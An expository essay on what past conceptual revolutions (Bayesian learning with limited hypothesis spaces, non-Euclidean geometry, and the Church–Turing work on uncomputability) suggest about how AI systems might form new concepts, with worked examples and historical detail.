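# What past conceptual revolutions in mathematics and physics suggest about AI concept formation

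## Hypothesis spaces, ontologies and new concepts

Historians of science speak of a conceptual revolution when researchers adopt ideas that their earlier framework had no place for. Mathematics and physics went through several between the 1820s and the 1930s. Mathematicians worked out geometries in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails. Most physicists gave up the assumption that a particle always has a definite position and speed, and adopted quantum mechanics, which generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that some well-defined mathematical problems cannot be solved by any mechanical method.

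These episodes bear on artificial intelligence because a learning machine also begins with a stock of ideas. Whether and how it can get beyond them matters to anyone who expects it to make discoveries, or who has given it a goal stated in terms of the old ideas. Comparing a nineteenth-century geometer with a neural network requires a vocabulary that fits both, and the usual one comes from probability theory.

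### Learning as weighing hypotheses

A learner, in this vocabulary, is anything that entertains several possible descriptions of the world and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. The descriptions are hypotheses, and the set of all those the learner is able to consider is its *hypothesis space*. Its *prior* is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The rule for shifting confidence carries the name of the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes:

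$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, $P(e \mid h)$ is the probability of the evidence $e$ if $h$ is true, and $P(e)$ is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over the whole hypothesis space. The left-hand side is the learner's new confidence in $h$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the update into two steps. The first sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, and the second scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Neither step can add a hypothesis to the space, and if $P(h)$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence.

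Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, "fair" and "two-headed", and gives each a probability of 1/2. The first toss lands heads. This is certain with a two-headed coin and 50% likely with a fair one, so the learner's probability for "fair" falls to 1/3. The second toss lands tails, which is impossible with a two-headed coin, so the learner becomes certain that the coin is fair. The coin then keeps alternating between heads and tails indefinitely, but the learner remains certain that it is fair and still puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before each toss.

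After twenty tosses, the observed sequence had a probability of only about one in a million under "fair". That looks damning. But Bayes' rule only ever compares hypotheses with one another, and a fair coin gives every possible sequence of twenty tosses the same one in a million. Things go very differently if the space also contains "strict alternation, starting with heads", even at a prior of one in a million:

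| Tosses seen | Confidence in "fair", alternation left out | Confidence in alternation, prior of one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | about 0.0001% |
| 2 | 100% | about 0.0008% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 100% | 68% |
| 30 | 100% | 99.95% |

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the general fact behind the last column. A Bayesian learner's total log loss can exceed that of any hypothesis in its space by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior, which is about twenty bits for a prior of one in a million. The fair-coin hypothesis loses one bit per toss relative to alternation, so the learner begins to favor alternation after about twenty tosses. If a hypothesis has a prior of zero, there is no limit on how much greater the learner's loss can be.

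*Realizability* is the assumption that the truth has at least some prior probability. Without it, the possible outcomes MIRI lists include false certainty and a belief that never settles. For example, suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the learner's confidence in the 60% hypothesis goes from 50% to 60% and back forever.

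One remedy is never to assign zero probability to anything logically possible, a norm that philosophers call regularity. This norm has technical difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who spreads confidence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, and thereby gives "exactly fair" a probability of zero without seeming irrational. That zero does little harm, since the person can still come to believe that the bias is very close to 1/2. The larger problem is that the norm helps only with hypotheses the learner can already state. The most ambitious way around this is Solomonoff's universal prior, which starts with every computable way of generating the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

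The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the creation of hypotheses abduction and the selection among them induction, according to a summary by the AI alignment writer Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2022). Bayes' rule is a theory of induction in this sense.

### What hypotheses consist of

The coin learner was limited by its concepts as well as by its short list of hypotheses. It modelled the coin as having one property, a fixed chance of heads, and each toss as a separate event. To state "strict alternation", it would have needed a relation its model lacked, between each toss and the one before. The kinds of things, properties and relations from which a learner builds its model of the world make up its *ontology*. If a concept is missing from the ontology, the learner cannot state any of the hypotheses that depend on it.

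The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts. Nicholas Shea's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept more exactly, as a mental representation that refers to something and can recombine with others in deliberate, conscious thought. Someone with the concepts of birds and of flying can think that birds fly. Shea separates the concept from the information a person stores under it, which he calls a conception. Most learning changes only conceptions. For example, finding out that Paris has a new mayor changes a person's conception of Paris but not their concept of it. To apply the definition to a machine, one has to drop the requirement of conscious thought and keep recombination. A concept is then a reusable element from which the machine composes hypotheses.

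### Three grades of novelty

New ideas differ in how much they change existing concepts. The least disruptive kind is *recombination*, in which a learner combines existing concepts without changing them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's example of a person who is moving house and starts to think about things to sell at a garage sale. The category may be new to this person, but it doesn't change anyone's concept of selling or of garages.

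A *new primitive* is a concept that the learner adds as a basic building block, making further ideas short to state and easy to find. A chess beginner who knows how the pieces move can already describe a knight attacking a king and a rook at once. Once the beginner has the concept of a fork, a plan like "tempt the rook onto a square where I can fork it" is a single thought that comes to mind during play.

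In *reconstruction*, old concepts themselves change, split or disappear. Small children tend to think "down" is the same direction everywhere, so they wonder why people in Australia do not fall off the Earth. Learning that the Earth is round and pulls things towards its centre adds a fact and also changes what "down" means. It is now a different direction in each place, so the puzzle about Australians no longer makes sense.

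Some philosophers have doubted that learning can do more than recombine existing concepts. Shea points out that if they are right, learning never increases what a thinker can express. He cites philosophical accounts of how a mind could introduce a representation with genuinely new content, and Susan Carey's detailed psychological account of how children acquire the concept of natural number. The chess fork doesn't help settle this question, since a patient beginner could have spelled it out from the rules. But it illustrates how a new primitive may greatly change what a learner is likely to think of without changing what the learner could say in principle.

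The grade also depends on which concepts the learner starts with. A learner that already thinks about earlier tosses and about sameness and difference can form the concept of alternation just by recombining those ideas.

Two existing classifications divide new ideas differently. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, distinguishes combinational creativity (unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas), exploratory creativity (finding what an established style of thinking already allows) and transformational creativity, which changes the style so that people can think what was previously "literally inconceivable". She compares exploration to noticing a village that was already on the road map, and transformation to changing the roads. Transformation comes in degrees, from building a new road to re-routing the motorway. New primitives can therefore fall into either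 of her last two categories. The fork is exploratory because the old terms could already define it, while a primitive they could not define would be transformational. Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. This distinction matters for a language model that was trained on text about most of the discoveries anyone would want to test it on.

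Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, turn Boden's idea into a diagram in which a conceptual space is a network of rules, each pointing to the rules it depends on, with axioms at the bottom. They prove that the element whose modification can affect the most others is always an axiom. This follows almost at once from the set-up, because whatever depends on a rule also depends on the axioms beneath it. They also cite Geraint Wiggins, who defines transformational creativity as exploratory search over the space of possible conceptual systems. His definition is a more serious problem for the whole classification. If Wiggins is right, whether a learner has left its hypothesis space depends on which space is meant. For example, a mathematician who abandons an axiom leaves the space of theorems that follow from it but is still inside the space of axiom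 systems.

*Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023) classifies new ideas by how they relate to what is already in the mind that acquires them. *Endosystemic* novelty fits into the existing system, as a new word fits into a language or a new function into a computer program. *Diasystemic* novelty consists of many coordinated changes throughout the system, as when a language changes its grammar or programmers rewrite their code in a different style. The distinction between these two roughly matches the one between new primitives and reconstruction. *Parasystemic* novelty forms a tight cluster of its own beside the older ideas, and *ectosystemic* novelty stays outside them with hardly any connection. Benson-Tilsen treats the four categories as overlapping. He suggests that most people who learn quantum mechanics keep their everyday physics, Newton's mechanics and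 the quantum theory side by side and use each where it works, although writers often treat quantum mechanics as a shift throughout the mind. His account seems right about students, but it leaves open whether the physicists who invented the theory went through such a shift.

### What a neural network can represent and what training finds

The coin learner's hypothesis space is easy to write down, but it is not obvious what a neural network's is. A network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and the function depends on its weights, which may number in the billions. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error on some examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The hypothesis space could be every function that some setting of the weights would compute, or only the functions that training reaches.

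A neural network's hypothesis space is enormous if it includes every function the network can express. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studies networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and so $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and the networks are large enough to express all of them. Drawing the weights at random gives something very like a prior, in which a function's probability is how often random weights produce it. That probability falls exponentially as functions get more complex. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends this approach in general, combining a flexible hypothesis space with soft preferences instead of hard exclusions. A prior probability of exactly zero, as in the coin example, is thus rare in networks, but many functions are so improbable,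 or so hard for training to reach, that the effect may be the same.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of ordinary training failing to find a solution that a network can represent. The researchers trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), with two layers and four attention heads, to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Trained only on questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% right, and a network with twelve layers and eight heads did no better. But the same small architecture reached 100% when the training examples at first included the written steps of the calculation and the researchers then removed those steps a few at a time, so weights that multiply correctly do exist. Under ordinary training, the network learns the first digit and the last three digits of the product but never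 the four in the middle.

Those digits depend on a running sum of all the digit products for a column plus the carry. Bai and colleagues could read this sum out of the successful network with a simple linear formula, but much less accurately out of the failed one. The failed network had room to represent the sum, but learned to do so only when they added a training objective that rewarded predicting it. With that objective, the network learned to multiply without ever seeing a worked example.

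How hard a solution is to find depends heavily on how the problem is laid out. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) arranges the digit products in a two-dimensional grid so that every step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is then enough. In other cases the obstacle is the algorithm. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) write known algorithms directly into a network's weights, proving that the network can run them, then check whether training finds anything comparable. Training does better with breadth-first search, which explores a graph in all directions at once, than with depth-first search, which follows one path at a time. Their preliminary hypothesis is that gradient descent favours shallow, parallel methods.

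A parity function reports whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Networks of modest size can represent every such function, but *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent cannot learn the whole class in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the input size. An almost correct guess about which bits count predicts no better than chance, so the error gives no information about how to improve the guess. The result covers only the worst case, so most targets may still be easy to learn. For simplicity, the proof also leaves out the stochastic version of gradient descent that practitioners use.

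The range of hypotheses open to a network also depends on its training data. Transformers can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to do this with linear functions. Networks trained on a narrow range of tasks could solve new tasks only from that range. When the training tasks were diverse enough, the networks switched to a solution that worked across the entire space of such tasks. Nobody could have predicted from the architecture alone which solution a network would learn.

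### Expressibility, discovery and goals

The multiplication network shows why it is useful to separate some questions that discussions of new concepts often conflate. One is *expressibility*, whether the old language can define the new concept, however long the definition. Another is *discovery*, whether a particular learner, given its prior, data and search method, will find the concept in a reasonable time. The network's weights could express the running sum, but ordinary training did not discover it.

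Neither answer determines what happens to *goals* that people stated in the old concepts. Someone who learns that "down" points to the centre of the Earth can still follow an instruction to keep the heavy end of a crate down, but can't carry out a plan to find the edge of the world and fence it off, because the world has no edge. An agent faces what AI researchers call an ontological crisis when it has replaced the ontology in which its goal was stated.

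## Non-Euclidean geometry: changing an axiom and reinterpreting the words

Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook from about 300 BCE, derives plane geometry from definitions, some general principles and five postulates. Under the fifth postulate, if a line crosses two straight lines and the inner angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, those two lines will meet on that side when extended far enough. Modern textbooks often give an equivalent version, that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line.

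Hardly anyone doubted the postulate, but many mathematicians thought it should be a theorem. Euclid had proved its converse, and the postulate makes a claim about what happens arbitrarily far away. A hyperbola approaches a straight line forever without touching it, and it isn't obvious that two straight lines can't do the same. *Johann Heinrich Lambert's memoir Theorie der Parallellinien* (Papadopoulos and Théret, 2026) cites an 1888 article that mentions 134 attempts at a proof. Some of these attempts only swapped one assumption for another. In a 1665 lecture, the English mathematician John Wallis derived the postulate from the assumption that any triangle has copies of the same shape in every size.

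### Theorems mistaken for absurdities

The Italian Jesuit Girolamo Saccheri tried a different method in 1733, assuming that the postulate was false and looking for a contradiction. The Alsatian mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert did the same in 1766, starting from a four-sided figure with three right angles. The fourth angle could be right, obtuse or acute. If it is right, the parallel postulate follows. If it is obtuse, some pairs of straight lines cross twice, which Euclid's other assumptions forbid. (Lambert knew that this does happen on a sphere, with great circles as the lines.) Neither man could find a real contradiction in the acute case.

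Saccheri showed that the hypothesis of the acute angle leads to straight lines that approach each other forever without meeting. He declared the hypothesis "absolutely false; because it is repugnant to the nature of straight lines" (MacTutor's translation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry* objects that he took his idea of a straight line's nature from Euclid, and so assumed what he wanted to prove.

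Lambert got further, proving that in the acute case the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees and that the shortfall is proportional to the triangle's area. He also found that lengths would have a natural unit. In Euclid's geometry a figure's shape doesn't determine its size, so people need a standard such as a metre bar to agree on a length. In the acute case the angles of an equilateral triangle fix the length of its sides, so one could specify a metre by naming an angle. Lambert admitted that this almost made him wish the hypothesis were true, but he complained that it would rule out figures of the same shape and different sizes and make trigonometric tables endlessly long.

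He also noticed a connection with the sphere. On a sphere of radius $r$, a triangle with angles $A$, $B$ and $C$ in radians has area $r^2(A + B + C - \pi)$. If the radius is the imaginary number $\sqrt{-1}$, then $r^2 = -1$ and the area becomes $\pi - A - B - C$. This is the formula for the acute case, and Lambert wrote that one should almost conclude that the hypothesis holds on an "imaginary sphere". His memoir ends with several sketches of a contradiction, and he acknowledged that most of them did not work. It first appeared in print in 1786, after his death.

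### Accepting the consequences

Lambert had taken up the problem after reading a 1763 dissertation by Georg Simon Klügel, which examined many attempted proofs and found all of them faulty. Klügel concluded that Euclid had been right to make the statement a postulate. From the 1790s the German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss worked on a geometry without the postulate, but fear of scandal kept him from publishing it. In an 1816 letter he mentioned the natural unit of length, as Lambert had, but called it a reason to regret that Euclid's geometry was true.

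Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia (from 1829) and János Bolyai in Hungary (1832) independently published what is now called hyperbolic geometry. Both assumed that many lines through a given point never meet a given line, and worked out the consequences as far as formulas for the sides and angles of triangles. Franz Taurinus had already obtained some of the basic formulas in the 1820s by calculating on a sphere of imaginary radius, so the formulas were not the main novelty. But Papadopoulos and Théret point out that Taurinus, like Lambert, was still looking for a contradiction. Bolyai and Lobachevsky thought the geometry might describe physical space and that observation would have to decide. Lobachevsky tried to settle the question using triangles formed by stars, but his results were inconclusive.

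The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* says it is still unclear why non-Euclidean geometry became easier to imagine after about 1800. It suggests that theorems had accumulated without a contradiction appearing, and that mathematicians had become comfortable with imaginary numbers. Neither reason proves that the geometry is consistent, since the next theorem might have produced a contradiction. Lobachevsky argued that his formulas matched those for triangles on a sphere so closely that a contradiction in his geometry would produce one in ordinary geometry too. Few people paid attention before the late 1860s.

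### Riemann's general notion of space

Bernhard Riemann approached the subject without starting from Euclid's axioms at all. In his 1854 lecture *On the Hypotheses which lie at the Bases of Geometry*, which appeared in print only in 1868, he described a general kind of space, now called a manifold, in which a fixed number of coordinates picks out each point. Coordinates alone do not determine any distances. A separate rule gives the length $ds$ of each tiny step, and adding up the steps along a path gives the length of the path. For spaces with the same curvature everywhere, Riemann wrote the rule as

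$$ds = \frac{\sqrt{dx_1^2 + dx_2^2 + \cdots}}{1 + \frac{\alpha}{4}\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \cdots\right)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the curvature. If $\alpha$ is zero, the rule is Pythagoras' theorem and the geometry is Euclid's. A positive $\alpha$ gives the geometry of a sphere, and a negative one gives Lobachevsky's. Euclid's geometry thus became one value of a parameter. Riemann concluded that Euclid's assumptions about physical space were hypotheses, very probable within the limits of observation but open to doubt for the very large and the very small. His framework also allowed the curvature to vary from place to place.

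### How a model works

The Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami answered the worry about hidden contradictions in 1868. He looked for surfaces in ordinary space on which the shortest paths behave like Lobachevsky's straight lines. The best he found was the trumpet-shaped pseudosphere, but it reproduces only part of the hyperbolic plane, so he also used a flat disc with an unusual rule for distance. David Hilbert later proved that no smooth surface in ordinary space reproduces the whole plane, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Beltrami interpretation* notes.

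Logicians call a set of objects, with a meaning for each basic word, a *model* of the axioms if it makes all the axioms true. The Poincaré disc, named after the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, is the easiest to work with. It uses Riemann's rule with $\alpha = -1$, drawn at half size so that the disc has a radius of 1.

| Word | Meaning in the Poincaré disc |
| --- | --- |
| Point | A point inside the disc, not on its edge |
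| Line | A diameter, or an arc of a circle that meets the edge at right angles |
| Angle | The ordinary angle between two curves |
| Length | Ordinary length, with each tiny piece multiplied by $2/(1 - r^2)$, where $r$ is its ordinary distance from the centre |

The multiplier grows without limit towards the edge. A point halfway from the centre to the edge is 1.10 units from the centre, a point 90% of the way is 2.94 units away, and a point 99% of the way is 5.29 units away. The edge itself is infinitely far away, so lines can go on indefinitely, as Euclid requires. Any two points also lie on exactly one line.

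But the fifth postulate fails. The vertical diameter meets the horizontal one at a right angle and passes through a point $P$ halfway from the centre to the top of the disc. A second line runs downwards and to the right from $P$, at 60 degrees to the vertical. The two inner angles on the right add up to 150 degrees, so according to Euclid this line should meet the horizontal diameter. Instead, it curves away and reaches the edge of the disc above the diameter. The same happens for every angle between about 36.9 and 90 degrees. At the lower limit, the line and the diameter approach each other forever and share only a point on the edge, which does not belong to the disc.

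Suppose somebody derived a contradiction from the axioms of hyperbolic geometry. We could replace "line" throughout the derivation with "diameter or arc of a circle that meets the edge at right angles", and replace the other words similarly. Each axiom would become a true statement about circles in Euclid's plane, and each logical step would still be valid, so the contradiction would now be in Euclid's geometry. Hyperbolic geometry is therefore consistent if Euclid's is. Poincaré, in an essay reprinted as *Poincaré on non-Euclidean geometry*, compares this to translating a German text with a German–French dictionary. The translation also explains why 2,000 years of attempts to prove the fifth postulate from Euclid's other axioms had failed. Such a proof would translate into a proof that only one line through $P$ misses the horizontal diameter, which is false.

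Beltrami's colleague Luigi Cremona worried that it was circular to describe non-Euclidean geometry using Euclid's. But the argument only has to show that non-Euclidean geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, and this doesn't require Euclid's to be the true geometry of space. According to MacTutor's *Eugenio Beltrami*, Beltrami wanted to give Lobachevsky's theory a real foundation without having to accept "a new order of entities and concepts". He had not set out to prove it consistent. It was his French translator, Jules Hoüel, who remarked in 1870 that the paper showed that the parallel postulate is independent of the other axioms.

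### A triangle that has only one size

Consider a triangle with angles of 60, 45 and 45 degrees, which no triangle in Euclid's plane could have because they add up to only 150 degrees. At curvature −1 its area is

$$\pi - \left(\frac{\pi}{3} + \frac{\pi}{4} + \frac{\pi}{4}\right) = \frac{\pi}{6} \approx 0.52$$

The shortfall behaves like an area because it is additive. If a line from one corner cuts a triangle in two, the two new angles at the far end of the cut add up to 180 degrees, so the shortfalls of the two pieces add up to the shortfall of the whole. Since the shortfall can't exceed 180 degrees, or $\pi$ radians, no triangle has an area greater than $\pi$, however long its sides.

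The angles also determine the sides. Hyperbolic trigonometry gives this triangle one side of 1.32 and two of 1.15. Doubling all three sides changes the angles to about 41, 28 and 28 degrees, so the larger triangle has a different shape. Its area is 2.8 times as large, rather than four times as in Euclidean geometry.

In hyperbolic geometry, no triangle has a smaller copy with the same angles. If one did, we could place the copy inside the original so that they shared a corner, leaving a four-sided region. Because the copy's angles equal the original's, the region's two angles on one side would add up to 180 degrees, and so would the two on the other side, for a total of 360. But a diagonal cuts the region into two triangles, and in hyperbolic geometry the angles of each add up to less than 180 degrees, so the total must be less than 360. Scale copies, which Wallis assumed, therefore exist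 only if the parallel postulate holds.

Very small triangles nearly follow Euclid's rules, because a small area means a small shortfall. If the natural unit of length were far larger than the solar system, no surveyor could detect the difference.

### What happened to the old concepts

Much of the old geometry survived. Euclid proved his first 28 propositions without the fifth postulate, and all of them hold in hyperbolic geometry, including the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Points, angles and circles keep their usual definitions.

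Hyperbolic geometry split the concept of parallel lines. In Euclid's plane, lines that never meet also stay the same distance apart, so it hardly matters which property defines the word. In the hyperbolic plane, no two straight lines stay the same distance apart, and a curve that keeps a constant distance from a straight line is not straight. Some lines that never meet approach each other forever, while others have one common perpendicular and move apart on both sides of it. Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky all kept the word "parallel" for the lines that approach.

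"Straight line" had combined two ideas from the start, the shortest path and a path that never turns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the confusion in eighteenth-century textbooks to this. The two ideas still coincide in the hyperbolic plane, but they can differ in Riemann's wider family of spaces. Someone who travels from London to Paris the long way round the Earth, along a great circle, never turns but doesn't take the shortest path.

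Other concepts kept their definitions but no longer applied to anything in the hyperbolic plane. A rectangle is still a figure with four right angles, but no such figure exists there, and an exact scale drawing of a house would be impossible. In the previous section's terms, this is a mild reconstruction, since a surveyor could keep using rectangles and scale drawings as excellent approximations.

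### Kant's view of space

The new geometry also challenged an influential theory of knowledge. Immanuel Kant had argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the truths of geometry are *synthetic*, meaning that they do not follow from the definitions of words, and *a priori*, meaning that people know them without relying on experience. He thought this was possible because space is a form that the human mind gives to everything it perceives. He regarded Euclid's theorems as certain and necessary.

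According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant never claimed that denying the parallel postulate was self-contradictory. A Kantian would expect other geometries to be logically possible but impossible to visualise. The existence of non-Euclidean geometry is therefore not enough to refute Kant, though Poincaré argued that if Kant were right, nobody could conceive of the contrary of Euclid's axioms or build a theory on it. Beltrami's result even supports half of Kant's view, because it shows that the parallel postulate can be denied without contradiction and so is not true by definition.

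The dispute was therefore about what people can visualise and what experience can teach them. The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz tried in 1868 to explain how people could come to know hyperbolic space intuitively, but many Kantians were unconvinced. The English mathematician Arthur Cayley maintained in *On the Non-Euclidian Plane Geometry* that the parallel axiom needs no proof because it is part of our notion of the space we experience. Bertrand Russell conceded more in 1897. He held that people know a priori only the geometry of points and lines without distances, so experiments are needed to determine whether space is hyperbolic, Euclidean or elliptic (closely related to the geometry of a sphere). None of these three geometries is general enough for Einstein's general relativity, in which curvature varies from place to place.

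Poincaré thought that no experiment could decide whether space is Euclidean. If astronomers found a huge triangle of light rays whose angles added up to less than 180 degrees, they could conclude that space is hyperbolic, or that space is Euclidean and light travels along curves. He called the axioms conventions and expected people to keep Euclid's because they are the simplest. The Italian mathematician Federigo Enriques replied that if an influence bends everything equally, and nobody can vary it or shield against it, it is not worth distinguishing from the geometry of space. Enriques seems to have the better argument. Astronomers would have the choice Poincaré describes, but they would be choosing between whole theories of light and space, and evidence can favour one such theory over another.

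The most defensible Kantian position is about the human mind rather than physical space. People may find Euclid's geometry natural and be unable to picture any other. But Poincaré suggested in *Science and Hypothesis* that beings with minds and senses like ours could grow up in a different world and construct a non-Euclidean geometry from their impressions. If so, even how natural a geometry feels depends partly on the learner's experience.

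### Which hypotheses a learner takes seriously

In the century between Lambert's memoir and Beltrami's paper, mathematicians could state the hypothesis that the parallel postulate is false, and they had correct theorems about what would follow. Unlike the coin learner of the previous section, which lacked the hypothesis it needed, Saccheri and Lambert had theirs but were trying to refute it, so each strange theorem looked to them like progress towards a contradiction. Yet a strange consequence counts against a hypothesis only if it conflicts with another accepted statement or with observation, and these theorems conflicted with neither. Measuring triangles could not show which geometry was true either, because the angles would be nearly the same in both at any scale a surveyor could reach.

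So the prior was part of what changed. Bayes' rule does not describe this change, both because it cannot raise a probability from zero and because the standard theory assumes that a learner already knows every logical consequence of each hypothesis, including whether the hypothesis contradicts itself. Lambert didn't know this and had no quick way to find out. Real learners have to work out which of their hypotheses are coherent. A model like the Poincaré disc can settle that question in one step, when proving thousands more theorems would have left it open.

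Reweighting does not account for Riemann's contribution. Denying one of Euclid's axioms leads to hyperbolic geometry, but nobody reached spaces of varying curvature that way. Once mathematicians had the concepts of a manifold and its curvature, they could describe such a space in a line and ask how curved it is at a given point. A learner that had only become less certain of the parallel postulate would have reached Lobachevsky's hyperbolic geometry, but would still have needed Riemann's new primitives to describe the space of general relativity.

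## Uncomputability and the limits of a computable learner

The geometers had an explicit axiom to deny, whereas the theory of computation grew out of a word, "procedure", that mathematicians constantly used without defining. In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements built from words like "not", "and", "for all" and "there exists". It can express the axioms of most mathematical theories, so such a procedure would have turned many open questions into routine work. The request became known as the *decision problem*, or Entscheidungsproblem.

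Mathematicians knew roughly what they meant by a procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, it is a finite list of exact instructions that produces the result in a finite number of steps, and that a person can follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. For example, anyone can test a formula built only from "and", "or" and "not" by trying every combination of true and false for its parts.

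This informal idea was good enough for recognising a procedure once somebody had found one. But proving that no procedure exists required an exact definition, because the proof had to cover every possible procedure, including those nobody had thought of.

### Making "procedure" precise

The logician Kurt Gödel laid the groundwork in 1931 by giving every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about numbers could also serve as statements about proofs. This let him construct an arithmetical statement that the leading formal system of the time could neither prove nor refute, provided the system was consistent in a slightly stronger sense than usual. His theorem did not settle the decision problem, because there might still have been a procedure for telling which formulas were provable.

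The American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing settled the question independently in 1936, each with his own definition. Church considered functions whose values one can obtain by a certain process of repeated substitution. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person doing sums on squared paper. He assumed that this person has only finitely many relevant states of mind, can distinguish only finitely many symbols, and can take in only a few symbols at a time. He pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

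A very simple machine, called a *Turing machine*, could therefore do the person's work. It has a fixed number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares, and it reads one square at a time. The current state and the symbol on that square determine its next step, which may be to change the symbol, move one square left or right, or switch to another state.

Since the rules of a machine form a finite table, Turing could write them as a number, much as Gödel had done with formulas. He then designed a *universal machine*, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. A program can thus take other programs, and even its own text, as input.

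### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or *halt*, and others run forever. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and otherwise it never does. The *halting problem* is to find a procedure that decides, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that there is none:

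1. Suppose there is a program $H$ that takes any program $p$ and any input $x$, always finishes, and correctly reports whether $p$ halts on $x$.
2. Write a program $q$ that takes a program $p$ as input and uses $H$ to find out whether $p$ halts when its input is its own text. If $H$ reports "halts", $q$ goes into an endless loop. If $H$ reports "runs forever", $q$ stops at once.
3. Run $q$ with its own text as input. If $q$ halts, then $H$ must have reported "runs forever", so $H$ was wrong. If $q$ runs forever, then $H$ must have reported "halts", so $H$ was wrong again.
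4. Anyone who had $H$ could write $q$, so $H$ cannot exist.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that this proof isn't in Turing's 1936 paper, although many textbooks credit it to that paper. Turing's machines print the endless digits of a number, so a machine that works correctly runs forever. He proved that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will keep printing digits forever. He imagined a machine that tests every machine description in turn and, when it finds the $n$th machine that prints forever, copies out that machine's $n$th digit. Eventually it reaches its own description. The digit it must copy is then the one it is about to print, so it gets stuck.

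From this Turing proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0, which is almost the same as the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the familiar halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the halting problem undecidable.

Turing then showed that the decision problem has no solution. He showed how to write a logical formula for each machine that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. A procedure for recognising provable formulas would therefore also decide which machines print a 0, which he had just proved impossible. Church had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier.

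The proof rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. It doesn't show that any particular program is beyond understanding, and many are easy to analyse. If a program halts, one can confirm this by running it and waiting. But waiting can't confirm that a program runs forever, because it might still stop later.

The idea of a solvable problem turned out to combine two separate properties, as the word "parallel" had in hyperbolic geometry. A question can have a definite answer in every case without there being a method that finds all the answers. Before 1936, mathematicians could state the decision problem and suspect that it had no solution, but they lacked the concept they needed to prove it.

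### Why agreement counted as evidence

An exact definition can still fail to capture the intended concept. Church and Kleene proved that Church's definition covers the same functions as a third one, the recursive functions of Gödel and Jacques Herbrand. Turing proved that his machines compute those functions and no others. Later definitions by Emil Post, Andrey Markov and others were also equivalent. The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that this class contains every function a person could calculate by following a procedure.

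If each inventor had drawn an arbitrary boundary around what is computable, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all the boundaries to match exactly. Gödel remarked in 1946 that computability was the first "absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", meaning that it does not depend on the choice of formal system. What is provable, by contrast, depends on the axioms one chooses.

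But agreement among the definitions alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone who proposed one had the same examples in mind and could have overlooked the same kind of procedure. Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after Turing's paper appeared. Turing's paper added an argument about what a person doing sums can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites as evidence that every function people have known how to calculate has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine.

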